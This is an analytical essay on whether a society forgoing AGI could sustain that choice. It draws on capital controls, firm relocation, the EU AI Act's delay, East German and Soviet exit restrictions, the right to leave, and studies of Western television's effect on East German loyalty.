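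Dooley (1996), in *A Survey of Literature on Controls over International Capital Transactions*, concluded that controls do affect the gap between yields at home and abroad. He found little evidence that they had helped governments to meet their policy aims, except by making government debt cheaper to service. The first finding is favourable to a restraining society, which needs to maintain a lasting gap in yields. But savers pay for the cheaper debt, because those who cannot invest abroad lend to their own government at low rates. If returns are 4 per cent at home and 12 per cent abroad, they forgo 8 per cent of their wealth every year. In a country whose private wealth is three times its annual income, that could cost savers, who are also voters, as much as 24 per cent of national income each year.

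Iceland imposed capital controls when its banks collapsed in 2008 and lifted most of them in 2017, so a small, open democracy can restrict outflows of money for eight years. But Icelanders accepted the controls as a temporary emergency measure.

Capital usually escapes controls through trade. An exporter who sells fish for $100 and declares $80 has moved $20 abroad without a bank transfer. If exports are 40 per cent of national income and exporters hide 5 per cent of their sales, 2 per cent of national income leaves each year, which is a tenth of all saving in a country that saves a fifth of its income. The country could tolerate that loss, but a wider gap between returns at home and abroad would give more people reason to cheat. The government would also have to decide, as part of its controls on people's movement, whether emigrants could take their savings with them.

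### Do strict rules drive industries away?

Economists have studied the relocation of firms most thoroughly in the case of pollution rules. According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, dirty industries move to countries with lax environmental rules. Early studies found almost no such movement, partly because they compared places at a single moment, and places with a lot of industry also tend to adopt strict rules. Later studies that followed the same places over time did find an effect. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that came under stricter air-pollution rules in the 1970s and 1980s with counties that did not, and estimated that the strict ones lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others over fifteen years. Moving between counties is about the easiest kind of relocation, since a factory stays in the same country and market, and the effect between countries looks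 smaller. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence and found that strict rules had small adverse effects on plant location, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy, and that closeness to customers and the quality of local workers mattered more.

These results probably understate how strongly a technology ban would push firms to relocate. Pollution controls add a few per cent to most firms' costs, whereas a ban on a technology that tripled returns would cost them far more.

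Genetically modified crops are a closer parallel. On 16 January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology division from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. In its press release, reproduced by the campaign group GM Watch in *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. The division's president also mentioned "regulatory conditions", according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). BASF had spent thirteen years getting European approval for one potato, Amflora, which produced starch for industry. Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012) reports that guards had to watch the test fields constantly, and that some 80 per cent of Germans opposed genetically modified crops in 2009.

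The move was modest. BASF planned to cut 140 posts in Europe from a division of about 840 people, but it was abolishing 78 of them altogether, which implies that only about 62 went abroad. BASF (2012) announced a further $33 million for laboratories in North Carolina, where it had run plant biotechnology since 1998. It also promised to strengthen its research in Berlin and Ghent because of the excellent universities there. It stopped developing crops meant only for European fields but kept European scientists working on crops for American fields.

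European regulators had approved Amflora, BASF's genetically modified potato, so BASF left at least as much for lack of customers as because of the law. Its departure did not weaken Europe's restraint. BASF at first kept its remaining potato applications alive, but a year later it announced that it would drop them (BASF 2013). Europe thus lost some skilled jobs, but also one of the companies most determined to change its rules. In Hirschman's terms, BASF's exit also removed its voice. A firm that stays and wants the rules changed may threaten restraint more than one that leaves.

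### The European Union's delay of its AI rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a test of what happens when firms stay, though a loose one because the Act regulates AI and does not forgo it. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as healthcare, policing and hiring. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them until 2 December 2027. It also gave systems built into products such as lifts and toys an extra year, until 2 August 2028.

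The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were unfinished. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, adds that member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, denied that the Commission was retreating.

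In July 2025, 46 executives from firms including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz called for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. They argued that the rules would keep European industry from using AI "at the scale required by global competition", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was unwilling to grant a general delay. The Commission proposed one four and a half months later.

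The US government's letter of April 2025 objected to a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). It did not object to the high-risk duties that Europe later postponed. But Washington also pressed more broadly. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an unnamed EU official had told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. A Commission spokesman insisted that the United States would not decide the EU's agenda.

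Critics attacked the delay from both sides. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Civil society groups thought they went much too far. Laura Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025), said the delays in writing standards were foreseeable and avoidable. In a letter, more than 120 groups called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

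The missing standards explain much of the delay. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* quotes the German lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who thought companies could hardly have met the 2026 deadline. Germany asked for an extra year on the same grounds, but warned against any change to the Act's structure. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, found the core duties substantively unchanged. The legislators also added a ban on tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which suggests they were not simply trying to deregulate as fast as possible.

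Yet the standards cannot explain everything in the package. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, and more than half of that came from relaxing a duty to train staff in AI, which did not depend on the standards. The standards also don't explain the exemption for machinery. Caroli describes relentless lobbying by industry to take all twelve groups of regulated products out of the Act, with personal support from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Only machinery was exempted, and the Commission must still write equivalent rules for it. Competitive pressure seems to have led to minor concessions and made the delay easier to agree, but the EU did not repeal the Act. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, competitive pressure will be a much better explanation.

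### When firms accept the rules of a large market

Firms often adapt to strict rules when the market is large enough to justify the expense. Suppose it costs a company €20 million to make a product comply with a country's rules, and the company earns €1 a year from each inhabitant. It recovers the cost in a little over two weeks in a bloc of 450 million people, but needs ten years in a country of two million, and may choose not to sell there. A large bloc can therefore impose rules that would leave a small country without suppliers.

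American AI companies mostly behaved this way. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that the companies had been "very proactive" in drafting the code of practice and had not pulled back when the US administration changed. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI later signed it, but Meta refused.

Whether a firm also applies European rules elsewhere depends on how much it costs to treat each market separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether AI developers will do so. After Europe's data-protection law, many firms rebuilt their systems once and saw no reason to run a weaker version in other countries. On one view, AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe. On the other, the European code's safety measures apply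 to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much and the European rules become the global minimum for companies that sign the code.

If manufacturers could cheaply make a separate version of a product for one market, that would frustrate a regulator who hopes to change how the world builds AI, but it would suit a society that only wants to keep AI out of its own life. Manufacturers could sell that society cars or hearing aids without AI, as some farmers raise cattle without growth hormones for the European market. The society would need enough customers to make the separate version worth producing, and some way to check that it contained no AI. Companies that make AI itself would have no version to sell there, and even a large population would not bring them back.

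## Exit restrictions and what they cost

A government that cannot persuade its people to stay may try to stop them from leaving. The best-documented attempt is East Germany's. East Germany wanted all the technology it could get, but it had given up private enterprise and free elections. Neighbouring West Germany had chosen both and was richer, and for twelve years East Germans could leave through Berlin with little difficulty.

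### East Germany before the Wall

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to GHDI, an online archive of sources on German history. An East Berliner could emigrate by taking a train to the western half of the city. Half a million people crossed between the two halves every day and could compare living conditions, according to the city's own account, *Construction of the Berlin Wall*. The writer Dietmar Schultke reports that some 3.5 per cent of East Berlin's population fled in 1958 alone.

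West German officials recorded the ages of the people who registered with them, and GHDI's *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone* reprints the figures. These are some of the years:

| Year | People leaving | Under 25 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 331,000 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 1957 | 262,000 | 52% | 4.9% |
| 1960 | 199,000 | 49% | 7.1% |
| 1961 | 207,000 | 49% | 7.3% |
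| 1962 | 21,000 | 39% | 25.8% |

Most people who left East Germany before the Wall had jobs, and about a fifth worked in industry. Only 1.9 per cent were in technical occupations in the mid-1950s and 2.9 per cent in early 1961, according to GHDI's *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*. But a 1971 West German survey found that 61 per cent of the early arrivals had more than basic schooling, against 39 per cent of locals.

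In an average year of the 1950s, about 12 of every 1,000 East Germans left. Ireland was losing 15 of every 1,000 a year at the end of that decade and kept its border open, so the rate of loss cannot by itself explain the Wall. An Irish labourer who moved to Birmingham was looking for work, and people did not see his move as a rejection of Ireland's political system. West Germans described departures from the East as voting with one's feet, according to the Berlin Wall Foundation's *Flight & Division*. East Germany's rulers had based their authority on the claim that they offered a better society, and every departure undermined that claim.

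Neuer Weg (1961), the journal of East Germany's ruling party, put the yearly damage from the open border at 3.5 billion marks, counting poached workers, currency speculation, commuters to western jobs and illegal shopping. The figure was propaganda for the Wall and deserves little trust, but the list includes three of the channels by which contact can wear a society down.

### What the Wall did

On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the Berlin crossing, and by the next year departures had fallen by nine-tenths. Some 787,000 people still reached the West before November 1989, about 28,000 a year, or an eighth of the rate in the 1950s. Most of them, around 570,000, had applied repeatedly to leave, although no law entitled them to go and officials punished them for asking. The government gave permission most readily to pensioners, whose departure saved it money.

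The Berlin Wall helped East Germany's economy at first. Time magazine reported, while Walter Ulbricht still led the country, that the Wall had contributed substantially to a rise in production by keeping technicians at home. But it did not remove people's reasons for leaving. East and West had been about equally rich before the war, and by 1989 output per head in the East was less than half the western level.

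East Germany needed about 47,000 troops to guard its border. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, 101 of them while trying to escape, according to the Centre for Contemporary History's *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989*. For the much longer border between the two German states, Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2017) gives 327 deaths since 1949, including 44 guards whose suicides the researchers connected with their service. The University of Greifswald's *Fatal Escapes via the Baltic Sea* (2025) documents another 135 deaths at sea. Only 913 of the 5,636 people who tried that route got through, according to visitBerlin's *The surveillance of the GDR's sea border*. The three death tolls add up to 602, not counting people who died on the borders of other communist countries.

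Far more people went to prison. *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* (2020) reassembled East Germany's secret database of prisoners from archives and found that the state jailed more people for trying to cross the border as economic opportunities in West Germany grew. If a society forgoes AGI behind a closed border and its neighbours' incomes keep growing faster than its own, it should expect to have to punish more people every decade to keep its population from leaving.

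In 1982, only 2.1 per cent of the people East German police arrested while fleeing were college graduates, while 36.8 per cent were skilled workers. Three-quarters were between 18 and 35. Graduates may have had more to lose by fleeing, or better ways to leave. Governments usually justify closing the border by the need to keep doctors and engineers, but in East Germany the restrictions fell mainly on young workers, who would probably have been easier to replace.

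### How leaving set off protest

In Hirschman's original theory, exit relieves discontent that would otherwise lead to protest. East Germany fitted this well for most of its history. The people most likely to organise against the government had gone west, and after 1961 the government sent others after them. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* examined more than 500 randomly chosen applications and found that the state was significantly more likely to approve applicants who had engaged in active opposition. This removed opponents, but it also gave people who wanted to emigrate a reason to engage in opposition.

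The closed border then failed at a point East Germany did not control. In May 1989 Hungary's reforming government began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria. Thousands of East Germans, who could travel to Hungary as tourists, crossed there or occupied West German embassies in Budapest, Prague and Warsaw. In September Hungary let all the East Germans there leave. That autumn, crowds in Leipzig and other cities began to demand reform. Some chanted "we want out" and others "we're staying here". On 9 November the Wall opened.

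According to the steam theory, the exodus should have quietened the streets. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, sought to explain why it did the opposite. Families had always planned emigration in secret, but in 1989 it became public. People who had kept their discontent to themselves could now see, on Western television and elsewhere, how many others shared it. Loyal citizens who had never thought of leaving also spoke up, because they feared the exodus would empty the country. Activists later told Hirschman that "we're staying here" had meant both that they would stay in spite of everything and that the rulers would not get rid of them so easily.

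Suppose 100 people in a town are discontented. If 30 leave quietly, 70 remain who might protest, and the town is calmer. If the evening news shows the 30 leaving, and 50 people who had been content conclude that things cannot go on, 120 might protest. The sociologist Steven Pfaff similarly argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point. In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) compared East German districts between 1984 and 1989 and argue that jailing opponents also made protest easier, partly because dissidents met in prison and came out with the standing to lead.

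In March 1990 East Germans elected a government that promised rapid unification, and in October their state ceased to exist. Voters abandoned the system within months of a peaceful reopening, which is strong evidence for the closure argument. Emigration is weaker evidence. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) notes that 14 per cent of East Germans had moved west by 1999, but output had meanwhile dropped by 30 per cent and unemployment had reached 33 per cent, and people leave a slump whatever they think of the old system. It is perhaps more surprising that six in seven stayed, although the richer country next door shared their language and recognised them as citizens.

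### The Soviet education tax

The Soviet Union barred nearly everyone from emigrating, and most of the exceptions were Jews bound for Israel. In August 1972 the government began requiring emigrants with higher education to repay its cost before leaving. A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 roubles when average pay was 130 to 150 roubles a month, according to Watching America's *An Obsolete Amendment*. That was about seven years' wages. Few people had that much money, so the tax effectively barred graduates from leaving unless relatives or foreign charities paid.

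*The Price of a Jew* (Shindler, 1972) reported an estimate that the tax would affect at least 30 per cent of those waiting for exit permits. According to a 1973 KGB report, graduates made up only 13.5 per cent of the roughly 29,000 people who left in 1972. The tax may explain part of the difference, but the Soviet state had less talent to lose through emigration than its leaders thought.

The Soviet Union's emigration tax hurt its trade with the United States. Senator Henry Jackson proposed denying the Soviet Union ordinary tariff rates as long as it restricted emigration, and Charles Vanik did the same in the House. Moscow waived the tax for a handful of people, but this did not impress Congress, according to JTA's *Congressmen React Cooly to Report of Soviet Waivers*. In 1973 Moscow stopped collecting the tax. Congress still passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and President Ford signed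 it on 3 January 1975, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*. The Soviet government withdrew from its trade agreement with the United States that month. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, then rose to about 51,000 in 1979.

So the threat of trade sanctions probably ended the tax, while the sanctions themselves achieved nothing obvious, much as Drezner's argument about hidden coercion would lead us to expect. Exit restrictions can, as in this case, give richer countries a popular reason to put trade pressure on a restraining society. The pressure can also outlast its cause. According to the Carnegie Council's *Jackson-Vanik* (2010), the amendment still applied to Russia that year, nearly two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

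### Debts, taxes and passports

Under a service bond, students make the same repayment in labour. The state pays for a student's training, and she agrees beforehand to work in the country for some years or return the money. Singapore attaches such bonds to its government scholarships. Bonds mostly delay emigration. Suppose a country trains 1,000 doctors a year, careers last forty years, and half of each class emigrates on graduation. The country has 20,000 doctors. If a five-year bond keeps the would-be emigrants for those five years, it has 22,500, an eighth more, plus anyone who marries or buys a house in the meantime and stays. The burden falls on students too poor to pay their own fees, since the rich can decline the scholarship or buy their way out. But bonded students agreed to the restriction, and East Germans did not.

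In the early 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing skilled emigrants after they had left. In the version he worked out with Martin Partington and others, rich countries would charge skilled immigrants from poor countries an income surtax of around 10 per cent for ten years, and the United Nations would pass the proceeds to the poor countries. An engineer who could earn $30,000 at home and $100,000 abroad would pay $10,000 a year and still be $60,000 better off, so the tax would compensate poor countries but keep almost nobody at home. If she used to pay 40 per cent of her income in tax, half of which supported other people, her departure costs her compatriots $6,000 a year. Ten years of the surtax would cover nearly seventeen years of that loss.

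The Soviet tax and Bhagwati's are both based on the claim that a graduate owes something to the public that educated her. The Soviet emigrant owed seven years' wages while she still earned a Soviet salary, whereas Bhagwati's tax would come out of the salary she earned abroad.

No group of rich countries has agreed to tax immigrants on behalf of their home countries, and without the help of those countries' tax offices a small state can hardly collect. Eritrea demands 2 per cent of its emigrants' income and withholds passports and documents from those who refuse. In 2011 the UN Security Council told it to stop using threats to collect. The United States does tax its citizens abroad, but it can press foreign banks for information in a way that a small state can't. If AGI left emigrants living on a basic income in the society that adopted it, a tax on their earnings would raise nothing, and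 their hosts would be unlikely to tax the basic income for the benefit of a country that had refused the technology.

A government can also take away the citizenship of those who leave, as the Soviet Union did to emigrants to Israel from 1967. The measure takes little effort and deters people who hope to come home, but it does not deter them where the new country offers citizenship at once, as West Germany did. It harms families most, since a daughter may be unable to visit her dying father. It can also provoke the people who remain. When East Germany expatriated the singer Wolf Biermann in 1976, during a tour of the West, prominent writers protested openly, and several later left themselves. A society that forgoes a technology might see one advantage in the measure, because emigrants who could not return could not bring back a taste for that technology. But it would also shut out those whom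 life abroad had disappointed, who could be the most persuasive defenders of the ban on the technology.

### The right to leave

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) repeats the right and binds the states that ratify it. Any limit on the right must have a basis in law, be compatible with the Covenant's other rights, and be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others.

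A government could try to fit almost anything under those headings, so the main limit is the word "necessary". In 1999 the UN committee that oversees the Covenant explained that a restriction must be the least intrusive one that will achieve its purpose, and that restrictions must never become the norm. A state may not, for example, stop someone from leaving merely because he knows state secrets. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights considered the convictions of former East German leaders for the border killings. East Germany had ratified the Covenant, and the court rejected the idea that preventing almost a whole population from leaving could be necessary to protect the state.

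A service bond would probably pass this test if the debt were reasonable, since the graduate can pay it and leave. The Soviet tax would fail, because a fee nobody can afford amounts to a ban. Bhagwati's tax does not restrict departure, though refusing a passport over unpaid tax would. Stripping an emigrant of citizenship conflicts with another clause of Article 12, which forbids states to arbitrarily deprive people of the right to enter their own country. Neither document obliges other countries to admit emigrants, so if societies with AGI closed their borders, even a fully respected right to leave would be of little use.

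### Consent and catastrophe

The moral objection to confinement is older than these treaties. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he had been free to leave Athens all his life and had stayed, which he took as agreement to its laws. Few citizens ever agree to their country's laws more explicitly than that. If staying is the main sign of consent, a government that closes the border can no longer claim that its people accept the restraint, or know whether they do. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant with no foreign language never had a real choice, and compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume meant to show that consent was a poor foundation for government, but his example also suggests that an open border proves less than Socrates thought, at least for those who lack the means to leave.

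Voting is another sign of consent. If citizens who can speak and organise freely keep re-electing governments that restrict emigration, the majority has consented to the restriction. The minority has not, and it has lost the freedom to leave, which people outvoted on other questions still have. East Germany allowed neither free elections nor free emigration until its last year, so we can learn little from it about what a free people might agree to.

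A defender of exit limits could argue for them without relying on consent. Governments quarantine infectious people without asking them because they endanger others. From March 2020 to November 2021, Australia barred its citizens from travelling abroad without special permission, to keep them from bringing the coronavirus home, and it remained a democracy throughout. If a researcher who emigrated to join an AI company raised the chance of a catastrophe killing eight billion people by one in a billion, her move would cause eight deaths in expectation, and keeping her at home for some years might seem a small burden by comparison.

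The calculation depends on a number that nobody can measure, and a nervous government could use it to detain anyone. It also assumes that the company would not hire someone else. Even if it were sound, it would justify holding back only a few hundred specialists for a limited time, not nurses or bricklayers. The case for holding them back also weakens as the technology matures. Before AGI exists, one gifted researcher who emigrates might bring a dangerous system closer. Once neighbouring countries have AGI and machines do most of the research, her arrival would change nothing there, and a government that still kept her at home would be protecting its way of life rather than the world. The Australian ban similarly made sense only until vaccines were widely available.

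### How to tell whether a mild rule is enough

The East German and Soviet cases cannot show whether milder exit restrictions are enough on their own, because both countries combined them with a ban. Service bonds offer a cleaner test. When a government introduces one for doctors, researchers can compare the last class without a bond to the first class with one, and keep tracking departures after the bond expires. If the same share of both classes has left by the tenth year, the bond only delayed the departures. If markedly more of the bonded class remain, the years of service gave them reasons to stay.

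Even a lasting effect might be too small. An exit restriction is enough if the society can train more skilled people than it loses, even as its neighbours get richer. The best evidence would come from a country that already had a bond or tax when wages next door jumped, leaving a gap like the one between eastern and western Europe when the European Union opened its labour markets. A fixed debt that deters people from leaving when wages abroad are twice as high may have no effect when they are five times as high. Researchers would also have to ask bonded graduates, preferably by secret ballot, whether they support the restraint on technology. If doctors stay for five years and then vote to repeal it, the bond will have kept them in the country without preserving the restraint.

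## Western goods, television and the end of Soviet-bloc legitimacy

The Berlin Wall stopped most East Germans from leaving, but they could still watch West German television every evening. If seeing a richer life is enough to dissolve people's loyalty, it should have done so in East Germany. The broadcasts were in German, 85 to 90 per cent of the population regularly watched them, and the government had largely given up trying to prevent this.

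### How the West became the yardstick

Soviet-bloc governments had invited comparison with the West by promising to overtake it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised that his country would soon surpass the United States in meat, milk and butter per head, and in 1961 his party's new programme promised to pass American output per head by 1970. Walter Ulbricht told East Germany's ruling party in 1958 that by 1961 East Germans would consume more of every important food and consumer good than West Germans did, but 1961 was the year his government built the Berlin Wall.

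Communist theory made such promises hard to avoid because it held that socialism would replace capitalism by producing more. If the shops ran out of coffee year after year, that counted against the whole system and not only against the minister for trade. Similar shortages in a monastery need not weaken anyone's faith, because the monks' beliefs don't promise material plenty.

Erich Honecker, who took over from Ulbricht in 1971, staked his popularity on cheap flats, cheap food and more goods. His government also ran the Intershops, which sold Western products for Western money. From 1974 East Germans could legally hold that money, so a pensioner whose sister in Hamburg gave her some could buy jeans and chocolate that a steelworker without Western relatives could not. The shops earned foreign currency, but their customers could see that the best goods came from the West.

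East Germans went without Western goods because their economy could not supply them, not for any purpose that they or their rulers valued. The country is therefore a severe test of whether people stay loyal when they go without. If most East Germans stayed loyal, a society that forgoes a technology for a reason its members share should be able to keep their loyalty too. If most did not, such a society might still do better, because its members would have a reason to go without. Because East Germany had a secret police, what people thought there is better evidence of their loyalty than what they did.

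### Districts without Western television

Hills and distance kept West German television signals out of the north-eastern corner of East Germany and most of the Dresden district in the south-east, which together held about a tenth of the population. Other East Germans called the Dresden area the "valley of the clueless". The state allocated jobs and housing, and people moved so rarely that few could have settled there or left because of television. Dresden also resembled other districts in housing and industry, and it had voted much as they did in 1946, in the last reasonably free elections. Researchers can therefore treat the lack of reception as almost random.

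*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a survey from between November 1988 and February 1989 whose results the East German state had kept secret. It covered 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults (average age 23). They filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and dropped them into a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent never watched Western television, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere.

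Kern and Hainmueller compared places with good and poor reception of Western television. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the regime probably sought out Western programmes. They estimated that 62 per cent of respondents would watch if they could receive the signal and would not if they couldn't. If average support for the regime, on a scale from one to four, were 0.13 higher where reception was good, and television caused the whole difference by affecting only those 62 per cent, its average effect on them would be 0.13 divided by 0.62, or about 0.21.

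Their actual estimates were close to that. Watching Western television raised agreement with three statements, about belief in Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and how its leaders used power, by 0.19 to 0.26 points. They estimated that support rose by an average of 11 to 15 per cent. They found much the same in a 1984 survey, and again when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also received very little Western television.

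Kern and Hainmueller found that young East Germans who watched West German television most nights supported their own government slightly more than non-viewers did. This does not fit the simple story that people who see a richer life want it and turn against a government that cannot provide it. The researchers favour escapism as the explanation. Viewers were clearly more satisfied with their leisure options, by 0.4 on a five-point scale, in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. They also felt a little less attached to West Germany, perhaps because its programmes showed them crime and unemployment, but that difference may be due to chance.

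Applications to emigrate also tended to be more common where people could not receive Western television. In 1988 the Dresden district, which included areas without reception, had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, while the other seven districts averaged about 6. East Berlin had 11.8 despite excellent reception, so television was not the only influence. But the pattern also held within the Dresden district, where counties without reception averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception.

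In the East German town of Weissenberg, residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials asked the state to leave it alone. They wrote that people were much more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but in August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, legalised nearly all private dishes. Three months later the government stopped distributing *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine that had begun to print frank articles about Stalin. NZPA-Reuter's *Glasnost passing East Germany by* described the leaders that December as anxious about the effect of glasnost, the new Soviet policy of openness, on an increasingly disenchanted people. They could dismiss West German television as the voice of the class enemy, but they could not dismiss ideas from Moscow that way.

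The survey should be read with caution because it covered only young people and compared those who had Western television with the few East Germans who lacked it. Angry petitions from places with poor reception suggest that exclusion was a grievance, which a society that kept foreign television from everybody might not create. *Media's role in the making of a democrat* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2020) found the opposite effect on loyalty. In its survey data, East Germans with access to Western television were less loyal to the regime, and areas that had received it went on to give fewer votes to extremist parties of both left and right. The direction of television's effect on loyalty is therefore unsettled.

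### What viewers wanted and what they bought

Western television did increase people's wants. Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen*, used the same survey, which asked how important it was to respondents to acquire things such as land, a house or an expensive car. They estimated that watching Western television daily instead of never raised the chance of having high material hopes from 9 to 14 per cent. Surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched it, showed no regional difference in hopes for income, which supports the idea that television caused the later gap.

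The same 3,564 people provide evidence that Western television increased both material ambition and support for the regime. Hyll and Schneider treat people as less content the more their wants exceed what they have, so wanting more should have made viewers less content. Better entertainment may have more than made up for that effect. Someone can want a Volkswagen, know she will never get one, and still prefer life with *Dallas* in the evening to life without it.

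After unification East Germans could buy the goods they wanted. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, by Bursztyn and Cantoni, compared 9,305 households in 1993, some from areas that had received Western television before 1990 and some from areas that had not. It found no sign that households from areas with Western television spent more, saved less or borrowed more, as would be expected if television had left people wanting more goods. It could rule out that they spent over 1.5 per cent more in total.

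The mix of goods did differ, with households in the former reception areas spending about 1.5 per cent more on a type of product for each extra minute a day of advertising it had received on the main West German channel in the 1980s. Soap, toothpaste and similar products had been advertised for nearly three minutes a day, and spending on them was about 4.4 per cent higher. By 1998, in a second survey of 11,794 households, the difference had almost disappeared. The difference may have been larger in 1990, before anyone measured it, but even then television seems to have influenced which goods people bought much more than how much they spent in total.

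One reason may be that East Germans without Western television already knew what the West had to offer. BAT Leisure Research Institute's *New representative survey in the GDR* (1990) found that 39 per cent of East Germans and 45 per cent of West Germans wanted what it called "experience consumption", so wishes were already similar a few months after the Wall opened. People in Dresden also had Western relatives, parcels and Intershops. The regional studies all measure only what television added to the knowledge people already had. If everyone knew that West Germans were richer, and that knowledge was undermining the regime everywhere, Dresden and Leipzig would look alike and the studies would find no effect.

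### Protest and visits from relatives

Hirschman thought that seeing others leave, on Western television and elsewhere, helped to bring East Germans on to the streets in 1989. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) reports a test of television's role by Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern. They collected data on 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, largely from police and secret police records. Controlling for more than twenty differences between counties, they found no effect of Western television on the likelihood of protest. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier article, which The Monkey Cage excerpted in *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

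*Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, reports a similar result for an earlier revolt. Observers on both sides had credited RIAS, an American radio station in Berlin, with spreading the East German uprising of June 1953. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found no evidence that it did, and suspect that ties between people mattered more. In October 1989, people in Dresden could likewise learn without television that others were leaving, because trains carrying emigrants from Prague to the West passed through the city's main station. Thousands of people fought the police there.

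Personal contact seems to have affected loyalty more than broadcasts did. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, and it gave districts near the border simpler procedures than those further inland. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compared districts just inside and just outside this border zone. Those inside had 13.5 per cent more visitors. In 1989 they had 25 per cent more days of protest, and in March 1990 the ruling party's successor had a 9.6 per cent lower vote share there, a drop of only about one and a half percentage points given its 16.4 per cent share nationally. People inside the zone also cared less about being dutiful and performing well at work, both of which the state had promoted.

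All the districts Stegmann compared could receive Western television, so it cannot explain the difference in protest between them. The districts were also alike before 1972 in their 1946 vote, 1953 protests and party membership. He drew 500 imaginary zones at random and found that differences as large as the real ones would have been unlikely without the policy. Still, a 13.5 per cent rise in visits seems a small cause for a 25 per cent rise in protest, and something else about the zone may have contributed.

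If the result holds, a plausible explanation is that visiting relatives from the West could answer questions about rents and wages, and their families could tell when they were boasting. A society that forgoes a technology might then have more to fear from visiting relatives and returning emigrants than from foreign films, although an AI system, unlike 1980s television, can respond to questions and objections.

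### Why 1989 and not earlier

Consumer envy explains the direction the Soviet bloc took better than it explains the timing of the collapse. The gap in living standards had been visible since the 1950s, and by 1988 most East Germans had been able to watch Western television for at least fifteen years. Envy should have built up gradually and caused the most unrest where people saw the most of Western life, but Dresden, where reception of Western television was poor, was one of the first cities to riot. The Soviet Union, where few people could receive Western television, also collapsed.

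Debt and lost income do not fully explain the fall of the Soviet bloc's communist governments, because some that owed little fell too. From the 1970s several of the bloc's governments borrowed from Western banks, partly to keep their people supplied with goods. A debt at 8 per cent doubles every nine years if the country borrows more to pay the interest. On 30 October 1989 East Germany's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, warned the Politburo that just stopping the growth of the debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 per cent in the next year, and would make the country ungovernable. The Soviet Union had lost much of its export income when the oil price halved in 1986. But Czechoslovakia owed little, and Romania had repaid nearly all its debt by the spring of 1989 by leaving its people short of food and heating. Both countries' communist governments fell within seven weeks of the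 opening of the Berlin Wall.

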